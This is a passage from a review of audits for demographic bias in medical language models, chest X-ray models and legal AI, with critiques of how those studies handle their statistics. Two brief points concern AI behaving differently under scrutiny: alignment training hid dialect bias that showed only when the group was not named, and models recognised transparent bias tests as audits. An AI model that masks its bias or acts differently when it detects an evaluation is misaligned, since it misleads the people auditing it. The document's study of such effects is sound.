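In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions about discredited racial beliefs. According to Young and Matthews, the team asked each question five times, and every model repeated some of the myths, though not consistently. Google's Med-PaLM 2 later rejected false claims about race and brain size, but *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that some of the other behaviours remained.

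Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 19 training cases in which race and gender should not have affected the diagnosis, with 25 runs for each identity. In seven cases, identity significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One patient was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 put glandular fever first for all white patients, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. In the other runs it put gonorrhoea of the throat first.

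In a separate case of possible heart disease, GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important in 70.5% of runs for a man and 57.5% for a woman. No group did worse in every case, so an average over all cases could have hidden these differences. Noise is unlikely to explain the diagnostic results, because the audit repeated every prompt and corrected its diagnostic comparisons for multiple testing.

### The Nature Medicine audit

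Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a much larger audit in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, reports in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

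*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that covers the study, reports that the largest effect was in mental health assessments, which the models recommended about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for Black and homeless patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

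Bellibatlu and colleagues note that Omar's team re-ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Overall rates can stay steady while individual answers change, so this result doesn't show how much single decisions vary by chance. But random changes don't favour one group, so they can't plausibly explain a sixfold difference between groups.

### Changed answers and changed explanations in 2026

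A 2026 clinical study by Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, titled *Beyond Accuracy* like the EEG study described earlier, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without an added sentence giving the patient's race and sex. Answers changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate, at 16.0%.

An identical prompt would also have produced some changes, so the 20.3% isn't a measure of bias. Given the noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, it could be mostly noise or mostly a real effect. Besides stating race and sex, the added sentence made the patient 45 years old whenever a question's opening gave no age, even if the case concerned a newborn.

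A model can also keep its answer but change its explanation, and an explanation that assumes a patient drinks or skips medication may influence the doctor who reads it. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* found a similar problem when an older model, GPT-3.5, rewrote patients' histories. Its rewording was biased in 16 of 200 reports, including an invented safari trip in South Africa for Black men.

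Purkayastha and colleagues scored how much each explanation changed between versions and used GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, to flag stereotypes in the text. The model produced 3,128 flags, but 1,932 were in a category called "Other", and no doctor checked its judgements.

The drift score can apparently rise just because explanations are worded differently. In one of the paper's examples, MedGemma gave the same answer in all seven versions and the judge flagged no stereotypes, yet the drift score was 0.22, above the model's average of 0.169. Explanations need a noise floor too, and a doctor who doesn't know the patient's identity should read a sample of them.

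### A null result in pain treatment

Doctors have often undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients, so a model trained on their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews looked for this bias in November 2026 and didn't find it. Their first study tested four open-weight models on six cases, with four races and two sexes. The second tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions with reasoning on and off, and analysed 58,080 responses.

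None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Only 25 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction applied within a single configuration. All six favoured Black patients, who were given a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often than white men.

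The evidence is strong on pain ratings but weaker on opioids. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid. Some disparities in treatment by human clinicians are smaller than that. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid for similar pain. The second study was more precise and ruled out differences of more than 10 points in opioid offers for 229 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases.

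Some of those comparisons had little chance of revealing a bias, however. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other group could be offered one much more often. The expert's answer in all 50 cases was to offer the low dose, so the test can't show whether models are quicker to refuse some patients when refusal is right.

The models differed far more from one another than they did between patients. The table shows results with race and sex stated.

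| Configuration | White men offered an opioid | White men offered the high dose | Largest difference in offers for another identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed, run locally | 74% | 6% | 0 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, 16-bit, run by a provider | 76% | 31% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | +2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | +1.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% | +10.3 points |
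| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | −0.7 points |

A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect its patients' doses much more than their race or sex. The two Gemma rows are for the same trained weights, yet the high dose was five times as common in one as in the other. Numerical precision, software, provider and prompt template all differed, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, an audit of one copy of a model isn't a reliable guide to another.

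### Why the audits disagree

Newer models may be less biased. *Q-Pain* found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2021, and Young and Matthews found no such disadvantage in recent models on 50 of the same cases. But in *EQUITRIAGE*, another 2026 audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions in five recent proprietary models. Many of these changes could be noise, given the noise floors above.

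Results also depend on which patient identities an audit tests. Omar's largest reported effect was for LGBTQIA+ patients, whom the pain audit didn't include. Young and Matthews also describe a 2026 triage study by Jarrett, Yun and colleagues, in which a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Differences in the identities tested may explain part of the disagreement, but not Omar's results for Black patients.

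Those results may depend on the task. In many emergency cases, it is unclear whether someone needs a mental health assessment, and an assumption about the patient can easily affect the answer. Pain ratings left less room for such assumptions, because the clinical details explained at least 79% of their variation on the Q-Pain cases. The required format may matter too. Young and Matthews asked for a few fixed fields and one sentence of explanation, and a full note might reveal more. They also cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) in which asking models to rank applications instead of rating them had effects as large as the demographic effects.

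Finally, the audits measure different things. A change rate counts every altered answer, including noise, while an average difference lets opposite changes cancel out. Their results can therefore both be correct for the same model. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run Omar's cases and the pain cases on the same current models, with the same identities and a noise floor for each decision.

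### What outputs can't show about the source

An audit can show that a model treats two patients differently, but not why. The source could be web text, medical adaptation data, alignment training or the hospital's own prompt. Young and Matthews suggest that alignment training may explain the slight shift in favour of Black patients, but they didn't test this. Finding the source requires changing one factor at a time, as in the crossed design or the opioid experiment with models trained on different corpora.

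Examining a model's internal probabilities can expose a bias without showing where it came from. Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and gender into 98 sentences from hospital notes and measured the probability ClinicalBERT assigned to certain words. "Requested", "agreed" and "declined" were all less probable for Black patients than for white men, although "requested" was almost twice as common in the notes on Black patients. This mismatch doesn't show whether the association came from BERT's general pretraining.

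The word counts behind that comparison also look very small. The published rates for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000 words, as they would be if the sample for that group contained only about 2,100 words. If so, one more use of a word could reverse a difference. The paper's tables also list only 17 of its 32 significant results.

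## Auditing medical image models across patient groups

Counterfactual tests are easy to run when a patient's identity appears in text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), for example, gave three models 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Auditors can't swap the patient's identity in an X-ray, because sex affects the whole image and nobody knows how to isolate the signs of race. They have to compare error rates across groups of real patients, who also differ in age, illness and the scanner used.

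### Ranking, thresholds and comparable patients

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A hospital also sets a threshold, the score above which the model reports a disease. If one group's scores are generally lower, fewer of its patients, both healthy and sick, will pass the threshold, even if the AUC is the same for both groups.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found signs of this in 117 chest X-ray models. Each used frozen features from one of nine public pretrained models to detect one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. These are the median results for patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital:

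| | White patients | Hispanic or Latino patients |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 100 scans without the finding | 28 | 13 |
| Detections per 100 scans with the finding | 70 | 50 |

The models missed half of Hispanic patients' findings, but someone who looked only at false alarms would think they worked better for this group. An audit should therefore report AUC, false alarms and missed disease for each group. False negatives usually matter more than false positives, but the reverse is true for the label "no finding", where a false positive means the model has classified a sick patient as healthy.

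The groups also need to contain comparable patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used a MIMIC-CXR test set in which 36% of Black patients' scans had no finding, compared with 29% of white patients' scans, and Black patients were about five years younger. When the researchers resampled the test set to match the racial groups in size, age and disease prevalence, the false positive rate for "no finding" fell from 25% to 21% for Black patients and rose from 19% to 20% for white patients. Most of the original gap in false positive rates therefore came from the mix of patients.

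Rebalancing also did not close a gap in CheXpert, a collection of scans from Stanford. Before rebalancing, the model detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 71% of affected scans from Black patients and 77% of those from white patients. Afterward, the figures were 72% and 78%.

Rebalancing reuses scans from small groups, so it adds no new information about them. The CheXpert test set has only 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients. The published 95% interval for the model's detection rate on these scans was 80% to 88% before rebalancing and 80% to 82% afterwards. The second interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats copies of the same scans as new evidence.

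### A 2-point gap in a small group

Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of the 2,509 "no finding" scans from white patients in that test set and 78% of the 312 from Black patients. The standard error of the difference is:

**√(0.78 × 0.22 / 312 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,509) = 0.025, or 2.5 points**

The 95% interval is the 2-point gap plus or minus 4.9 points, so the model could be anywhere from about 7 points worse for Black patients to about 3 points better. The hospital would need about 6,500 such scans from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap.

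Even this interval is too narrow if some patients had several scans, because scans from the same patient are not independent. Lotfinia and colleagues found that treating them as independent understated chance differences in detection rates by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for this widens the interval to plus or minus 7 points. They also shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. Testing by image still gave a "significant" difference in false positives 52% of the time, compared with 5% when testing by patient.

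Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served one is also misleading because the gap can never be negative, so chance alone tends to produce one. With four racial groups in the Boston data, the typical AUC gap expected from chance alone was 4.6 points, and the typical observed gap was 6.0.

### Encoding race and using it

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from images in which doctors can't see it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that did this with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from outside hospitals. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and using a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. A ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole, so cropping or covering one area won't remove the information.

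Other kinds of medical image may carry less information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that predictions of race from heart ultrasound videos were less accurate, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on characteristics that merely correlate with race.

To test whether a diagnostic model encodes race, researchers freeze its features and train a new final layer to predict race from them. Glocker and colleagues explain why success doesn't prove that the model uses race in its diagnoses. The following invented example has two features and four patients:

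| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A diagnostic layer that adds the two features separates sick patients from healthy ones and gives both patient groups the same scores. A new layer that subtracts one feature from the other identifies the group perfectly. So the features contain information about the group, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

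Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether disease classifiers use patient characteristics. They took frozen features from six pretrained models, removed the part that a linear formula could use to predict a characteristic, and retrained the classifiers.

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removing it |
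|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing race barely changed the average AUC gap between racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070. This is good evidence that these classifiers did not depend on a simple race signal. However, a more flexible network could still identify race afterward, with an AUC of 0.91, so a fine-tuned model might use the information that remained.

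*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a pretrained chest X-ray model, while keeping its weights frozen: adding a single layer, a small network, or a much larger attention module that draws on several of Rad-DINO's layers.

| Added part | AUC for pneumonia | AUC for identifying Black patients |
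|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.791 | 0.893 |
| Small network | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Attention module | 0.855 | 0.946 |

The attention module was the most accurate on all eight diagnostic labels, but it narrowed racial gaps only for some, such as lung lesions, and not for others, such as pneumonia. A version restricted to Rad-DINO's early layers encoded race less strongly than one using its late layers (0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95), yet it had some of the largest gaps between groups. In this study of one model and one hospital's images, how strongly a version encoded race poorly predicted the size of its gaps between groups.

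Researchers still disagree about whether encoding demographic attributes makes a model less fair. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) concludes from X-ray, skin and eye images that it leads to fairness gaps. Encoding and fairness gaps can occur together in some models, but not necessarily in all. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes checking whether fairness changes as a model encodes an attribute more or less strongly, which is more informative than measuring encoding once.

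### Six pretrained models and a scratch baseline

None of these encoding tests shows whether pretraining caused a gap. Khan, Afzal and colleagues came closer in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (2023), where they fine-tuned six pretrained models on the same X-rays and compared them with a baseline trained from scratch. Three of the models were pretrained on everyday photographs and three on medical images. In each set, one model had learned to fill in hidden parts of an image and another to match altered copies of the same image. These four models shared one transformer architecture, and the other two were large convolutional networks.

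Khan and colleagues used 127,118 CheXpert scans from 42,884 patients. They fine-tuned all the weights on 76,205 scans and balanced the test set by demographic group and disease prevalence. They measured fairness by the gap in AUC between subgroups.

Medical pretraining gave higher accuracy than pretraining on photographs but larger performance gaps between sexes and between racial groups. Most pretrained models were still fairer than the baseline trained from scratch. The exception was the medical model that had learned to fill in hidden parts of scans, which had a larger racial gap than the baseline. All six models did worse on average for women. The medical models tended to perform better for white and Asian patients, while those pretrained on photographs tended to perform better for Black patients.

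The three medical models averaged an AUC of 81.6, with a sex gap of 1.39 points and a race gap of 3.12. The three models pretrained on photographs averaged an AUC of 80.4, with a sex gap of 0.78 points and a race gap of 2.94. Khan and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the 0.18-point difference in the race gap could easily be due to chance.

The model that fills in hidden parts of an image was also pretrained on different amounts of medical data. The last row shows the same method pretrained on everyday photographs.

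| Pretraining images | Average AUC | Sex gap (points) | Race gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 79.97 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
| CheXpert, a larger collection | 80.98 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| Both | 81.38 | 1.29 | 2.82 |
| ImageNet photographs | 79.3 | 0.92 | 2.77 |

The gaps shrink as the medical collection grows, but size may not be the reason. The test scans also come from CheXpert, so the second and third models were pretrained on images from the same hospital as the test scans. Pretraining on all of CheXpert instead of 30% of it reduced the race gap by only 0.01 points.

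Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of scans from white, Asian and Black patients, to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the fine-tuning data. This is close to the crossed design described earlier, with several base models and two versions of the adaptation data. All the pretrained models now had smaller race gaps than the baseline trained from scratch, and the medical model that had done worst benefited most. But the models pretrained on photographs were still fairer in most comparisons.

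Balanced fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed only part of the difference between the two kinds of pretraining. Balancing the data also left only about 17,000 training scans, so the sizes of the gaps between patient groups before and after balancing aren't comparable. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers pretrained on photographs for twice as many epochs as the medical ones, which might explain some of the remaining difference. Since the baseline trained from scratch had gaps too, much of the unfairness didn't come from pretraining.

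### Models that hospitals can't fully retrain

Some developers provide only a model's features, so a hospital can't change how the model processes an image. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited one such model, pretrained on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They tested whether its features differed between the sexes and between three pairs of racial groups, along each of the three main directions in which the features varied. Ten of the 12 tests showed a significant difference, compared with four of 12 for a conventional network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned on CheXpert.

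Diagnostic performance also differed across patient groups. Glocker and colleagues scored the models by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Compared with their own average, classifiers built on the frozen features scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion. These differences are relative, so an 11% drop from an average score of 0.50 would be 0.055.

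The conventional network had smaller disparities and performed better overall. However, it also differed in architecture and pretraining data, and the researchers could fine-tune all of it, so it isn't a clean control. Freezing the features may explain part of the difference. Khan and colleagues found smaller gaps with full fine-tuning than with frozen features in both models they compared. In one model, the sex gap fell from 2.59 to 0.92 points.

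*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. It needs no fine-tuning. It compares an image with statements such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the better match.

On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of three radiologists on three findings, but its rates of missed disease varied more between patient groups than theirs did. On MIMIC-CXR, it classified sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. The age result is convincing because each of those two groups had more than 25,000 images.

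Some of the study's other figures are less reliable. On a Spanish collection, the largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. With only 102 cases of multiple nodules, the interval would normally extend more than 10 points either side. Some p-values in the comparison with radiologists are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is implausible for 666 images. The likely cause is a test that used repeated resamples of the same data as independent evidence.

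CheXzero's features also predicted race with an AUC of 0.78, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this might drive the bias. Kim and colleagues later tested the same model and found that removing the linear race signal lowered AUC by only 0.0013, although the gap between racial groups was 0.059. Pretraining without disease labels also had no consistent effect on fairness. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventionally trained network, but its gaps were generally larger on images from other sources.

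### When fine-tuning widens a gap

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model fairer, even when the data are balanced. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) took models that match images with text and fine-tuned them on X-rays balanced by age and sex. The accuracy of the best model, a version of MedCLIP, rose from 49.4% to 59.6%. After full fine-tuning, its F1 score was 71.1% for young men and 52.0% for young women.

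The researchers also measured how much true and false positive rates differed between men and women. Fine-tuning reduced this difference from 2.9% to 1.4% for GLoRIA, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, but increased it from 2.3% to 6.8% for another model. In general, every model except GLoRIA became less fair. Since all the models used the same balanced data, Sun and colleagues attribute the change to the models.

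The evidence is weak because the dataset had only 1,200 images across six diseases, with a fifth held out for testing. That leaves about 20 test images per disease for each sex. A detection rate of 60% measured on 20 images has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the change. The result is still a good reason to repeat the subgroup audit after fine-tuning.

### Labels, hospitals and scanner views

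Biased labels can hide a gap in accuracy between patient groups or create a false one. Many large X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in women, a model that correctly detects it in those scans will be charged with false positives, while a model that misses the same cases will appear correct. Balancing the number of women and men doesn't correct the labels, so an auditor needs doctors to relabel a sample of scans from each group without knowing who the patients are.

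Pooling data from different hospitals can also create misleading gaps. All the Hispanic test patients in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues came from Boston, while most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. In the pooled data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant AUC gap between racial groups, but none had one within either hospital.

The angle of the X-ray matters because hospitals often take bedside images of patients who are too ill to stand, and these look different from standard images. Age can also distort comparisons between patient groups. Within hospitals, 116 models had significant differences in false positives between patients with different insurance, but only 18 did once the researchers compared patients of similar age. Racial differences were more persistent. They were significant in 114 models within hospitals and remained significant in 88 after the researchers also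 matched patients by X-ray angle and age.

Those racial differences probably don't come from pretraining. Lotfinia and colleagues ran the same test on features from a network with random weights. Its typical gap in false positives was 9.3 points, compared with 9.2 for the public pretrained models and 9.6 for models pretrained on racially balanced data. Changing the threshold for each group might therefore help more than changing the base model, though the study didn't test this.

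The study's AUC results don't rule out inherited bias. An AUC gap between racial groups typically had to exceed about 8 points in Boston or 6.5 at Stanford to be statistically significant, before correction for multiple tests. The race gaps that Khan and colleagues reported were about 3 points, below both thresholds. The study also used only frozen features, so a fully fine-tuned model still needs to be compared with its own baseline trained from scratch.

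Many public image collections can't be used to compare a model's performance across patient groups. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) lists several large collections, including RadImageNet, that don't record patients' age, sex or race. A hospital that adapts a model using such a collection will need separate test patients whose demographic details it knows.

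## Auditing language models for legal use

A biopsy can sometimes show whether a diagnosis was correct, but no comparable test shows whether a criminal sentence was fair. Auditors therefore usually have to compare a legal model's outputs with judges' decisions, which may themselves be unfair.

The harm from an error depends on how the model is used. In research and drafting, the main danger is a wrong or invented authority, which a careful lawyer can catch by looking it up. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction is less likely to notice a mistake. Models that predict case outcomes or reoffending, or that help judges decide, can affect how long someone spends in prison.

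### Past judgments as the answer key

Developers train outcome-prediction models on some past judgments and test them on others. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues acknowledge in *FairLex* (2022) that the "correct" answers in such data are only what judges decided under a particular legal system.

Suppose judges refuse bail to 40% of defendants in one group and 60% in another, even though the cases are equally strong. A model that copies the judges' decisions is 100% accurate for both groups, so the accuracy gap between them is zero. A fairer model that refuses bail to 40% of each group can agree with the judges in at most 80% of the second group's cases, so it looks less accurate and less fair. A counterfactual test could reveal the first model's bias, because changing only the defendant's group would change some of its decisions.

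Chalkidis and colleagues measured subgroup gaps in models fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US and Swiss supreme courts, and Chinese criminal courts. The models predicted outcomes such as which human rights a state had violated or how long a prison term would be. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier on word and phrase counts, without pretraining. The table shows five of their ten groupings. Scores are F1 out of 100, and the spread is the standard deviation between groups.

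| Cases grouped by | Worst group, word counts | Worst group, pretrained | Spread, word counts | Spread, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State accused (European Court) | 43.8 | 44.9 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Applicant's age (European Court) | 40.9 | 46.2 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Language (Switzerland) | 46.8 | 65.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Area of law (Switzerland) | 40.9 | 56.9 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Region (China) | 25.5 | 56.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

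The worst-served group did better with the pretrained model in all ten groupings, and the spread between groups narrowed in nine. The exception was the grouping by the state accused of a violation, where the better-served group of states gained 11.7 points and the worse-served group gained only 1.1. Another table in the paper gives a wider gap for the same pretrained model, so the exact size is uncertain. The two kinds of model also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the word-count classifier had no pretraining and still performed unequally across groups, which shows that legal data can produce such gaps without it.

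Some gaps may come from the law itself. The pretrained Swiss model scored 83.4 on penal cases and 56.9 on public-law cases, although it had more public-law cases to learn from. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that Swiss penal judgments may be more uniform and therefore easier to predict. The group with the fewest training cases had the lowest score in only four of the ten groupings, so collecting more cases won't reliably close a gap.

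### Dialect and verdicts

The best-known legal audit varied only the defendant's dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers who say the same thing in different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, plus a second set of unpaired tweets.

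The researchers presented a hypothetical trial to 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The only evidence was one text by the defendant, and the prompts never mentioned race.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict the defendant of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence a murderer to death instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

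Hofmann and colleagues found the difference in convictions in every model they could test, and the difference in death sentences in all except T5. This agreement across models is better evidence than the published p-values, which seem to pool decisions that reuse the same tweets. They also found that single features, such as "finna" for "going to", were enough to trigger negative stereotypes, and that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar couldn't explain the results.

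The trials are very artificial. A tweet is not evidence of murder, and a real case file might outweigh the effect of dialect. The experiment shows that dialect can influence a model's verdict when the model has almost no other information, but it doesn't show how much dialect would change the verdict in a real case.

Alignment training made racial bias harder to detect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, and rated the traits the models associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when the prompt used African American English without naming it, a difference that could easily be chance. A court that tested GPT-3.5 only with prompts containing the word "Black" could have concluded that the bias was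 gone.

These models are now obsolete, but newer ones show similar associations. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also reports negative associations when prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, so alignment training doesn't always hide the bias. Neither study asked the models for verdicts, and it is unclear whether current models would still convict speakers of the dialect more often.

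### Names and writing style

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) tested non-legal advice to the public. They put 40 names into 42 prompts on topics such as buying a car, setting a salary or predicting an election, and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. GPT-4 suggested lower opening offers for a bicycle or car when the seller's name sounded Black or female, and names associated with Black women had the worst results overall.

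Adding the item's market value to the prompt made the offers almost identical, but adding only a description sometimes widened the gap between them. When the prompt included details of a house, GPT-4's output sometimes included an explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive area. A tool that estimates damages might likewise be fairer if the prompt included awards from similar cases, but the study didn't test this.

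Audits of newer models have produced conflicting results on name bias. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) made six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were popular, associated with white people and less stereotypically male. The size of the preference depended heavily on the sentence. Because the models had to choose with no other information, the test would reveal even a tiny preference.

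Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set more realistic tasks in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Their method detected biases they had planted, so the null result is informative. However, the models nearly always identified the more transparent tests as audits, and the advantage of being the first candidate listed was as large as any demographic effect.

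Of these studies, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest to legal work. It had two models rewrite 1,000 consumer complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles, which suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money. Older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but no gap in payment rates exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Payments were rare (about 9% of decisions in one comparison), so half a point is a relative difference of about 6%.

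Individual decisions were much less stable. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of these changes cancel out in a group average, so both results can be true. For one of the three systems, Priest estimated that a consistent effect of the writer's apparent background explained only 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the model that did the rewriting, the exact paraphrase, the order of the options and random noise.

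### Sentencing, bail and asylum

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a much larger test of sentencing. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases in which the detail could matter legally, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models proposed prison terms, and the researchers estimated the effect of each detail by comparing versions of the same case:

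**ln(months in prison + 1) = effect of the detail + baseline for that case + error**

Hu and colleagues tested 96 effects on sentence length per model, where an effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. Chance alone would make about five look significant, but 14 of the 15 models run at temperature 0 had more significant effects than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten of 13 models. Where sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones. Studies of human judges have found both patterns.

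More accurate models also had more biases. They may have learned to imitate biased judges, but random variation in the models' answers could also explain the pattern, because it makes a model less accurate and its biases harder to detect. The models' sentencing decisions changed in more than 15% of cases when a detail changed, and Hu and colleagues didn't subtract the changes that random variation alone would produce.

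None of the models was close to usable, with sentences off by an average of 65 months. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and without reasoning, so the results may not apply to the best models of late 2026, though newer models in the study were no fairer than older ones.

The results on bail show why audits need to measure overall accuracy as well as gaps between groups. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested models that process both images and text. All but one were less than 50% accurate, and they denied bail to most of the people who should have received it, whether those people were Black or white, male or female. The models' stated confidence was high in about 68% of the wrongful denials.

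A model's bias can also depend on the language it is used in. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models set the priority of emergency calls. Gender bias was much larger in Mandarin and racial bias was larger in English, so an English audit is a poor guide to bias in a service that uses another language.

Very little evidence covers asylum and family law. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes bias in language models' immigration decisions as under-explored, and *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), which concerns shared parenting under Czech law, calls its evidence preliminary.

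### Uneven knowledge of the law

A model can also inherit gaps in legal knowledge, which disadvantage people depending on where they live and which court hears their case. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and asked four models questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether it upheld the lower court's decision. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time.

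Those rates are for models from 2023, which answered from memory. The models were most accurate on Supreme Court cases and least accurate on cases from district courts, where most federal cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth, as measured by citations. The models were also more accurate on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s than on the oldest or newest ones.

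Among the appeals courts, the models were most accurate on those covering California and New York. This looks like an effect of how often a case appears in the training text, similar to what Jia and colleagues found for medical abbreviations. But prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the models did worst on the District of Columbia's appeals court, one of the most influential in the country.

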